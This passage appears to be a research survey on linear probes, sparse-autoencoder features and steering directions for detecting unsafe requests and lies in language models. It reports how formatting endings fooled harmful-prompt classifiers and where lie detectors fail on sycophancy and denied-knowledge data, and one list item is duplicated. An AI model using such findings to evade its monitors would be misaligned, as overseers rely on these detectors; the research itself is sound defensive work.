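Sparse features also helped a detector trained without harmful examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) identifies unsafe text by how far it departs from safe text. For models of 8 billion parameters or more, moving one anomaly detector from raw activations to SAE features raised its mean AUC from 0.692 to 0.806. Unlike a supervised probe, this detector can't use labels to find a useful direction, so it has more to gain from better coordinates.

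### Reading what a probe has learned

Even if a sparse-feature probe is no more accurate than other probes, the descriptions of its input features might reveal that it relies on something other than the intended concept. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found one SAE feature that separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then checked the final token of each text and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, while people's more often ended with a space.

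The logistic probe on the same dataset had an AUC of 0.975, but some of this performance probably comes from the final character of each text, so we can't conclude from the AUC alone that the model recognises machine writing. Retraining the probe with that character removed from every text would show how much it contributes.

The team first found the cue with the SAE, but they didn't need an SAE to find it. They ran the logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of general text, and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. Most were punctuation, which points to the same fault. The letter "Q" was also near the top, so the list still needs some interpretation. Likewise, both methods had found the mislabelled grammar sentences.

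Bricken and colleagues found a weakness in both the feature classifier and the raw classifier by reading the features. In their synthetic data, a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a word count or italic headers, was strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. They added each of three such endings to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers labeled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless.

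They compared this with an attack based on the raw coordinates with the largest weights, which suggested endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!" and worked far less well. But single coordinates are a poor way to read a dense probe, for the same reason that taking their maximum is a poor way to pool. Scoring general text with the whole probe, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, would have been a fairer comparison.

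A list of features still has an advantage over a single direction because it separates the cues, so researchers can inspect and remove each one. If a single-direction probe relies on final punctuation, formal words and length, its highest-scoring tokens mix these cues, and one may hide the others. Neuronpedia's ready-made feature descriptions also save work.

Sparse features can also reveal patterns that nobody has labelled. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for pairs of features that have unrelated descriptions but occur together more often than expected. This method recovered correlations that the experimenters had planted, such as one between Croatian text and heavy emoji use, while a language model reading the same texts found them only some of the time.

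Language models can do better with more structure. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model proposes surface patterns in a dataset and writes a true-or-false test in code for each. Unlike a feature's description, each test has an exact meaning, but it may miss cues that are hard to express as a rule.

### When the labels mislead

A language model usually writes a feature's description by summarising examples where the feature is active. The punctuation feature's description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", so someone who read only that would have missed the full stops. A feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

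One feature in the survey had a description about mathematical and programming notation. It was the best single feature for telling short texts from long ones, with an AUC of 1.000, and for three news-topic datasets, with AUCs of 0.988 to 0.991. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded from its behaviour across datasets that it was responding to the length of the text, which its description did not suggest. High scores on those three datasets may therefore be weak evidence that a probe of any type detects news topics.

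Probes also become harder to read as they use more features. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that a decision rule is hard to summarise once many features have nonzero weights, even if each has a clear description. Tillman and Mossing's probes used about 1,000 features, although ten were enough for a competitive result on harassment when labels were plentiful. Bricken and colleagues drew a small decision tree with three features: dangerous pathogens, spreading something through the air, and keeping a pathogen alive. It is easy to follow, but their trees were less accurate than logistic regression.

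The features also leave out information that a classifier can use. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on only the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or on the raw activations. Where the features did worse than the raw activations, adding this classifier's predictions to them closed the gap, but that extra input has no description.

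## Tests on data unlike the training data

Most of the comparisons so far took their training and test texts from the same source, but a deployed monitor may have to read texts from other sources. When a probe fails on new data, the fitting method may have picked a poor direction even though the training set supported a better one, or the training set may lack what the new data require. If another method trained on the same texts succeeds, the fitting method caused the failure. If every method fails but one succeeds once the training texts change, the problem was the training set.

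### From numbers to Spanish words

The claim that mean differences generalise about as well as logistic regression comes from transfer experiments by Marks and Tegmark. They used fixed templates to write eight sets of statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, with negated and combined versions of some. Three more test sets, adapted from other researchers' work, contain messier claims. Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on one or two sets and tested it on the others, in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

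The tests covered logistic regression, the mean difference and contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. Contrast-consistent search takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart.

The mean difference did worse than both other methods in the 7B model, but all three did about equally well in the two larger models. In those larger models, every method trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements was more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words, a subject with no obvious link to comparing numbers. The mean difference did badly once in the 70B model, when it was trained on city statements and their negations, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

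The choice of training statements also made a clear difference. Adding negated city statements to the training data helped mostly on negated Spanish statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither kind resembles most of the test sets. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for these two kinds of comparison, so a probe trained on one could easily rank false statements above true ones on the other. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

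Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on ordinary text with no truth value, labelled by whether its last token was likely or unlikely. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and the model's log probability correlate at 0.95. They could do worse than guessing on datasets where that correlation is negative, such as the negated Spanish statements (−0.89). Accuracy consistently below chance indicates that a probe detects a real feature whose relation to the label has changed sign.

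A much broader comparison in 2024 trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, covering eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Each probe was trained on up to 400 questions and scored by recovered accuracy, which is its accuracy on a dataset divided by the best accuracy any probe reached on that dataset. The best probe, a mean difference from layer 21, recovered 92.8% on average. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%.

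However, recovered accuracy makes weak probes look better than they are. On a balanced dataset where the best probe is right 60% of the time, guessing recovers 83% of that accuracy. The experimenters also chose the winner from 1,500 candidates using validation questions from the target datasets, which isn't possible when the new data are unknown.

In the same comparison, the discriminant probe did better than the plain mean difference on data like its training set and worse on other data. The two-coordinate example showed how this can happen when correlations change. The probe's correction may also be poorly estimated, because 400 questions with one true and one false answer each give only 800 activations for 5,120 coordinates. The correction then depends partly on directions along which the training data hardly varies but another dataset may vary a good deal.

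### Sparse features on new kinds of text

The case for sparse-feature probes should be stronger on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training set.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on data unlike the training data for eight of their tasks. For three, they changed the language of the texts. For another three, about historical figures, they altered the names or used cartoon characters instead. For the last two, they used existing, harder versions of the grammar and entailment tasks. They trained the probes on the original texts and tested them on 300 of the new texts per task. As with flipped labels, they compared logistic regression directly with a single sparse-feature probe instead of running the quiver test.

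Logistic regression generalised better overall. The team chose this SAE, with 131,000 features and an L0 of 114, because its features have public descriptions. An SAE with a larger L0 might have narrowed the gap, since a larger L0 generally helped in their other tests.

One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 when the sentences were in English, but 0.64 when they were in French. When GPT-4o translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", is accurate but doesn't specify a language.

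Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether the probes failed because they used irrelevant features. For three tasks, they took the eight features with the largest mean differences and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. They concluded that the probe for recognising politicians needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so most of the problem seems to be that relevant features stopped working on the shifted data.

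A common objection to sparse-probing tests is that they ignore the one thing an SAE adds, the ability for a person to read the features and remove the bad ones. The o1 experiment allowed bad features to be removed based on their descriptions. It gives little support to the idea that removing features would fix these probes, though it covered only three tasks and the descriptions can be wrong.

Sparse-feature probes also did worse in a 2025 experiment on harmful requests, which used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for the words in a dangerous request.

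An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the shifted prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse, although it improved after the experimenters fine-tuned the SAE on chats. With five or more features, the sparse-feature probe was almost perfect on familiar prompts, but its performance fell more than the linear probe's on the shifted prompts, which was the opposite of what the experimenters had expected.

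The researchers had also used the SAE to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a final bracket, and removed them before the comparison. Without this step, the linear probe might have learned the same cues and transferred less well. Since the linear probe succeeded after training on the same texts, the SAE probe's failure on these texts was due to the method. The SAE may lack a good feature for harmful intent, or the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept. In the second case, even a perfect SAE would have several features that each partly match harmful intent, and a probe limited to a few of them would still have trouble.

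### Four kinds of lie

Lies are harder to detect than false statements about cities because the words alone may not reveal them. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared several probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by language models. They used four of its parts:

- In the convincing game, the model has to persuade a user of something about itself that it doesn't believe, such as that it is human.
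- In the harmful quiz, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge.
- In the harmful quiz, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge.
- In denied knowledge, the model claims not to know how to do something dangerous, although it does.

The probes were trained on other material, including 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a set of dialogues with fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The two-dimensional probe first projects each activation onto two directions, one for truth and one for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). The polynomial probe adds products of pairs of coordinates. The null-space probe repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction that classifier finds.

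The probes in the last two rows of the table instead read the final token of an added question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. Both are logistic probes, one trained on different data and one on half of the test dataset. Each cell gives the AUC at 20% and at 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

| Probe | Convincing game | Harmful quiz | Gender secret | Denied knowledge |
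|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| Two-dimensional | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Null-space | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Polynomial | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.12 |
| Mean difference | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.14 / 0.19 |
| Added question, other training data | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.12 |
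| Added question, same dataset | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the mean difference was generally the weakest of the structured probes. It averages 0.41 over the eight figures, against 0.47 for logistic regression. But the whole gap comes from the convincing game. On the other three datasets, the mean difference averages 0.37 and logistic regression 0.36.

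Both of those averages are poor. When probes fail to transfer, the choice of method makes little difference. In the deeper layer, four of the five probes in the upper rows have an AUC of 0.31 or 0.32 on the harmful quiz, and all five have an AUC between 0.12 and 0.19 on denied knowledge. The mean difference's 0.19 is not a useful improvement on logistic regression's 0.13, because an AUC below 0.5 means the signal is reversed, and 0.19 is only a weaker reversal.

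Flipping the probe's sign would turn its AUC of 0.13 into 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents fabrication as the inverse of denying dangerous knowledge. The same result could arise if the fabricated answers in the training data tend to be more forthcoming than the honest ones, because the probe may then learn to detect forthcoming answers. In the denied-knowledge set, the honest answers admit knowledge and the lies deny it, so such a probe would rank them backwards. This would resemble the likely-token probes, which worked only when likelihood and truth were correlated.

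Recall in this study is hard to interpret because it uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 and is reported without a false-positive rate. On the harmful quiz at the shallower layer, logistic regression has a recall of 0.96 and the mean difference has a recall of zero, although their AUCs are 0.64 and 0.62. The two probes rank the answers about equally well, but their scores fall on different sides of the threshold.

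Using sparse features instead of raw activations changed the results only slightly. Moustafa and colleagues trained the same probes on raw activations from Gemma-2-27B and on the features of an SAE with a width of 131,072. Averaged over the four datasets, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on SAE features. The mean-difference probe's AUC was 0.46 on raw activations and 0.48 on SAE features. The study includes no significance tests.

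### Why the mean difference fell behind

In Marks and Tegmark's larger models, the mean difference performed about as well as logistic regression. In Moustafa and colleagues' convincing game, it scored much lower than logistic regression, by 0.14 at one depth and 0.40 at the other. Several differences between the datasets could explain the contrasting results, but the models and layers also differ.

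Marks and Tegmark designed their training sets so that the true and false statements differ in little besides truth. Each city appears in one true and one false statement. They chose the false countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China", for example, isn't especially likely to be true. Features of the city or the country therefore mostly cancel in the mean difference. In a dialogue, a lie can also differ from an honest answer in length, tone or how much it leaves out, and the mean difference includes any of these differences that are consistent across the training set.

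Noise affects the logistic direction too, so its presence alone can't explain why one method is affected more. But logistic regression can give a noisy feature less weight, which the mean difference can't do. Template sentences contain little such noise, whereas conversations contain plenty.

The two studies also used different tokens. Marks and Tegmark took activations at the punctuation mark ending each statement, where their experiments showed that LLaMA-2-13B combines information about the whole statement. When they used the last word instead, the top principal components sometimes captured which word it was. Moustafa and colleagues trained on every token of an answer and averaged the activations for testing. The activations at many of those tokens contain more information about the word than about whether the answer is a lie.

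One result from the SAE comparison fits this account. On the convincing game, switching from raw activations to SAE features raised the mean difference's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63, while logistic regression stayed at 0.67. The mean difference depends on the scale and choice of coordinates, so changing them could improve it more than logistic regression. But this result comes from one dataset and one model, and the improvement could be luck.

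The mean difference isn't always the best choice, even with clean data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared it with logistic and discriminant probes on carefully filtered true and false claims, and chose logistic regression for its performance across domains. Training both probes on the city statements and on the dialogues, using the same model, layer and tokens, would show how much the training texts matter.

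### The same probe with other training data

Much of the problem lies in the training set, as the bottom two rows of the table show. Both rows are for logistic probes that read the same token after the same question. The probe averages 0.41 when trained on other data and 0.93 when trained on half of each test dataset. That gain of 0.52 is several times the 0.07 difference between the best and worst of the five methods in the upper rows.

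Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.93 figure is optimistic. A probe trained and tested on halves of one dataset can use any cue that happens to separate its classes. The perfect AUC on the gender secret shows that the activations contained the information needed to label these answers, and that none of the probes trained on other datasets detected it reliably, but it doesn't show that the probe learned to detect lying.

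The type of lie in the training data also mattered. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic probes with DolusChat examples of only fabrications, only exaggerations, only omissions, or all three, and also with no DolusChat examples. No single type was best everywhere, and the full mixture was never best. Omissions worked best for denied knowledge at both depths, which makes sense because denying knowledge means holding something back.

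In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked at how to build a training set when no real lies are available. They trained probes on pairs in which a model was given the same factual statement as its own answer, once under a system prompt telling it to be honest and once under one telling it to deceive. Each example was labelled by the instruction the model received. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't just check whether the statement was true.

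Researchers trained 2,000 logistic probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, facts, layer and tokens, and measured how much of the variance in AUC came from each choice. The prompts accounted for 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%.

These shares depend on how varied the tested options were. The fact sets were all short factual statements, so swapping one for another was a small change. The prompts covered many kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and the full collection included control prompts about jokes and role-play. A sweep with more varied training texts and more similar prompts would give the prompts a smaller share. Every probe was a logistic regression, so the analysis can't compare the effects of the prompts and the fitting method.

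The results on ten deception datasets show the practical effect:

| Training prompts | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen by test score | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the pair using the test scores. When they instead picked the best pair on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so part of the advantage is real. In artificial datasets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching prompt beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

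The largest gain came on MASK's known-facts dataset, where the AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 with a prompt about lying under pressure. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, but truthfully answers a question about faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flags this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with a prompt about overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react to a model departing from its assigned role.

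Even with the best prompts, probes did much worse than those trained on part of each test dataset, which had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Switching from logistic regression to a mean difference wouldn't make up for training examples that lack the right kind of deception.

### When transfer fails but a shared direction exists

Ying and colleagues examined whether such failures mean that a model has no general representation of truth. They collected five kinds of claims: true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction and in ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a logistic probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. It also worked on some existing tests of strategic deception, but not on two other datasets.

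The first of two datasets contains sycophantic lies. The model answers a science question without context, then answers it again for a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match the user's, the new answer counts as a lie. In the second dataset, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts as the lie. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of claims had an AUC of about 0.55 on these two datasets. A probe trained on the second dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary claims.

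The labels in the inverted set deliberately reverse factual truth, so a perfect truth detector would rank its examples backwards. To succeed on both this set and ordinary claims, a probe has to take account of the instruction as well as the statement.

Training a model as a chat assistant also affected how well probes transferred. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on other truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. The fitting method was the same, so a probe that transfers in one version of a model needs to be tested again in the next.

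Ying and colleagues then asked whether the directions of two probes could predict transfer between them. The ordinary cosine did so only moderately, with an *R*² of 0.56. They had much more success with a version that uses the covariance Σ of all the test activations:

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_AᵀΣ*w*_B / √((*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_A)(*w*_BᵀΣ*w*_B)).

Here *w*_A is the probe trained elsewhere and *w*_B is one trained on the test domain. The *R*² was 0.98. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Two directions with a low cosine can still give similar scores if they differ mainly along dimensions where activations hardly vary. That may be why Yao and colleagues' directions for rhetorical questions transferred between Twitter and Reddit despite their low cosines.

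Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but the discriminant probe suggests one. If *w*_B is the discriminant direction for the test data, then Σ*w*_B is a multiple of the test data's mean difference Δμ, and

cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) ∝ *w*_A · Δμ / √(*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_A).

The right-hand side is the gap between the test classes' average scores under probe A, divided by the spread of the scores, and AUC depends largely on this ratio. The probes were logistic, so the relation is only approximate, but one would still expect a very close fit. The measure therefore helps explain transfer but doesn't forecast it, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUC directly.

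Ying and colleagues trained one logistic probe on all the domains together, and it performed about as well on each as the best separate probe. The model, layer and method stayed the same, so the failures to transfer between pairs of domains came from the training sets. They also extracted several orthogonal directions that each worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading.

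Joint training is a weaker test than transfer because the training set includes examples of every domain. It can show that one direction works across those domains, but not that the direction will detect a new kind of lie. A direction that combines a separate cue for each domain could pass the same test. Persona coordinates also bring in outside information, through role-played characters, and depend just as much on which characters researchers include. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible, and warn that a new type of deception may still go undetected.

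## Whether the direction is repeatable and steers the model

Two probes can label texts about equally well and still point in very different directions. This difference matters to anyone who takes the direction to be the model's own representation of a concept, or who adds it to the activations to change what the model does, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants the labels.

### Good probes almost at right angles

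*How Language Models Choose Sides* compares three directions fitted to the same activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The model received conflicting system and user instructions, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain prose. Each probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

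| Classifier | Best balanced accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant probe | 0.97 | 26 |
| Logistic probe | 0.92 | 20 |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.81 | 14 |
| Surface features only | 0.80 | none |

The classifier in the last row used which pair of instructions was in the prompt, how each was phrased and which of the two came from the system, but no activations. The mean-difference probe hardly improves on this classifier, so the probe may detect little more than the type of conflict.

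Even the discriminant probe's lead of 0.17 may be an overestimate, because the surface classifier only adds up a separate effect for each of these facts. Suppose the model tends to produce JSON whoever asks for it. It then follows the system when the system asks for JSON and the user when the user does. Predicting this requires combining two facts, which the surface classifier can't do. A probe could learn the combination without detecting how the model settles conflicts.

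The absolute cosine, averaged over layers, was 0.022 between the mean-difference and discriminant directions (an angle of about 89°), 0.069 between the mean-difference and logistic directions (about 86°), and 0.296 between the discriminant and logistic directions (about 73°). Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the mean-difference and discriminant directions are only slightly closer than chance.

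*How Language Models Choose Sides* describes the three directions as perpendicular to the same separating hyperplane, which can't be literally true because a hyperplane has only one perpendicular direction. The accuracies also differ. A likelier explanation is that the discriminant probe, with 5,000 texts and almost no shrinkage, puts most of its weight on directions in which activations barely vary and which contain little of the mean difference.

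### Fitting the same probe twice

A direction can also change when one fits the same kind of probe to new texts. Take the earlier example with 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and a true Δμ of length 4. Two mean differences from separate samples share the true part but have unrelated errors, so with *n* texts in each sample the cosine between them is about

‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + 4*d*/*n*).

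With 512 texts per class, the cosine between the directions is 16/(16 + 16) = 0.5, although each direction has an AUC of 0.98. With 128 per class, the cosine is 0.2 and the AUC is still 0.90.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability on real activations in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They used pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They repeatedly split 15 topics into two groups, fitted a direction to each group and took the cosine between the two directions. Keeping each topic within one group stops shared topics from raising the cosine.

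They did this for mean differences and for the weights of logistic probes, in three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama. Some of the results were:

| Model, language and pooling | Mean difference | Logistic weights | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, English, mean | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, English, last token | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, English, last token | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
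| AfroLlama, English, mean | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Yoruba, last token | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.27 to 0.51 |

Mean-difference directions agreed better in all 23 comparisons. The interval for the gap included zero in six of them, five of which were in Yoruba.

The comparison favours the mean difference, because Said and colleagues chose each layer to maximise the agreement of mean differences on ten other topics. Logistic weights might have agreed better at other layers. Said and colleagues also used one fixed penalty for every logistic probe, with only about 60 training texts in each half. A stronger penalty turns the logistic direction towards the mean difference, so it would probably have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

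Low agreement between logistic directions also matters less for detection than it appears from the figures. Ying and colleagues use a covariance-weighted cosine to show that two directions can give similar scores if they differ mainly where activations hardly vary. Those differences still matter for steering, because adding a vector shifts the activations along every component of it.

High agreement doesn't prove that a direction represents the right concept. In AfroLlama's Yoruba activations, a mean-pooled sentiment direction from layer 2 had a self-agreement of 0.943, but its absolute cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997. Said and colleagues would have chosen that layer if they hadn't excluded layers whose sentiment direction overlapped with length.

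### Measuring the effect of a push

Marks and Tegmark's steering measure is the normalised indirect effect. The model reads a statement and labels it true or false, and *D* is the probability it gives to "TRUE" minus the probability it gives to "FALSE". Then

NIE = (*D*\* − *D*⁻) / (*D*⁺ − *D*⁻),

where *D*⁻ is the average over false statements, *D*⁺ the average over true ones, and *D*\* the average over false statements after the push. If *D*⁻ is −0.5 and *D*⁺ is 0.5, a push that raises the false statements to 0.27 has an NIE of 0.77. That was the mean difference's score in LLaMA-2-13B, against 0.13 for logistic regression. In LLaMA-2-70B the two methods were much closer.

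Part of the gap may come from how far each direction pushed the model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, adopt both the measure and Marks and Tegmark's way of scaling directions. Under this scaling, a push of strength 1 moves the negative examples' average score along a direction to the positive examples' average. For a direction at an angle θ to the mean difference Δμ, this push has length ‖Δμ‖cos θ. In Kazei's refusal data, the angle between the two directions is 63°, so the logistic push would be 45% as long as the mean-difference push, and its component along Δμ would be 21% as long.

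A high NIE means that a direction can change the model's answers, but the model may not normally use that direction. Suppose an output depends on *x*₁ + *x*₃, and *x*₃ is zero on every ordinary text. Adding to *x*₃ changes the output as much as adding the same amount to *x*₁, even though *x*₃ never affects the output on ordinary text. To test whether the model normally uses a direction, researchers can remove the variation along it and check whether the output changes, as Elazar and colleagues did for parts of speech.

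### Steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker accounted for unequal pushes by comparing directions at the same level of side effect. They steered LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with their λ family of directions, which runs from the discriminant to the mean difference. To steer, they added *a*‖*x*‖*w* to an activation *x*, where *w* is the direction and *a* sets the strength.

The side effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push, measured on 200 neutral sentences. It is zero if the push doesn't change those probabilities. The budget is the side effect of a mild mean-difference push, and every other direction's effect is measured at that budget.

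For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the correct answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the model read the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones. Here the mean difference's own effect is 1, and τ is again the average within-class variance:

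| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

Detection was best near λ = τ, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ. So in all six cases the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, though it usually wasn't the mean difference itself.

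They repeated this at ten layers, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they compared the values of λ within one standard error of the best detection with those within one standard error of the best steering. In 59 of the 60, the values for steering gave directions nearer the mean difference. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer the model at all. The tests are far from independent, because they include neighbouring layers of one model with the same texts, but the consistency is still impressive.

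The assumption that only the part of a push along Δμ affects the behaviour explains much of the pattern. At λ = τ the direction had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as one along Δμ. The predicted effects were therefore between 0.33 and 0.63 of the mean difference's. For truthfulness, these predictions were close to the measured effects in LLaMA and Qwen but too low in Gemma. For sentiment, the intermediate directions in LLaMA and Qwen steered better than predicted, so the part of the push at right angles to Δμ must have helped.

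Gemma's mean difference is the clearest case of a direction that steers the model but barely detects the concept. It had an AUC of only 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, yet pushing along it changed the model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker think that a large component of this direction helps with neither detection nor steering.

These results are for directions computed from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with trained logistic probes. Steering's side effect on neutral sentences may also differ from how much it disrupts the task itself.

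### When an intermediate direction steers better

The table shows gains of up to 51% over the mean difference. Choosing the best λ after seeing the results would exaggerate such gains, so Sadeghi and Becker chose it on one half of their held-out data and measured the gain on the other. They counted a gain only if it was at least 10% and its 95% interval excluded zero.

For sentiment, an intermediate direction passed this test in all three models, with gains of 27% to 56%. But the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. When the directions were computed from the steering prompts instead, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. An intermediate direction may therefore help mostly when the fitting texts differ from the texts being steered, perhaps because the mean difference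 then includes features irrelevant to the prompts.

For truthfulness, no intermediate direction passed at the main layers, where the largest gain was 9.6%. Some passed at other layers, including layers 16 and 18 of LLaMA and six of the ten layers in Qwen. Several of those gains were at layers where the mean difference steered weakly. At layer 20 of Qwen, for example, the best intermediate direction changed the answer gap by 0.30 and the mean difference changed it by 0.13, but at layer 14 the mean difference changed it by 0.59. Choosing a better layer seems to matter more than choosing a better λ, although the comparison is inexact because the side-effect budgets differ between layers.

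The steering method also mattered. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, intermediate directions beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen. But for the intermediate directions, the rotation's gate opened more on the task texts than on the neutral ones, so these directions got a larger push than the budget implied.

They also steered towards "unknown", using a direction that separates questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts from questions it answered correctly at least once. On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The direction chosen for detection raised it by 32, 28 and 18, so the two directions clearly differed only in LLaMA. A random direction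 with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Without such a control, researchers can attribute an effect to a concept when steering in almost any direction would produce it.

They also fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text and used them to transfer the directions. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the amount by which the target probe's AUC exceeded 0.5, while a transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect. These percentages measure different things, and the probes' losses look smaller because AUC changes little near its ceiling. On a scale without that ceiling, probes still transferred better than mean differences in nine of twelve cases.

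### When the measures of steering disagree

Bajwa and Poesio tested three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B: deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy. They steered the model with a mean-difference direction, a logistic regression direction and the direction from an attention-pooled logistic probe. To measure the NIE, they shifted the model's activations on a transcript and asked it whether the transcript showed the behaviour. They also steered the model while it wrote its own reply, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence.

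The mean-difference direction steered the model best for deception and high stakes, as measured by NIE, although logistic regression detected both best on new data. On conversations from a new source, at a steering strength of 2, the high-stakes mean-difference direction had an NIE of 1.34, compared with 0.68 for the attention direction and 0.32 for the logistic regression direction. Steering changed how the model judged conversations, but the ratings of its own replies hardly changed with any of the three directions.

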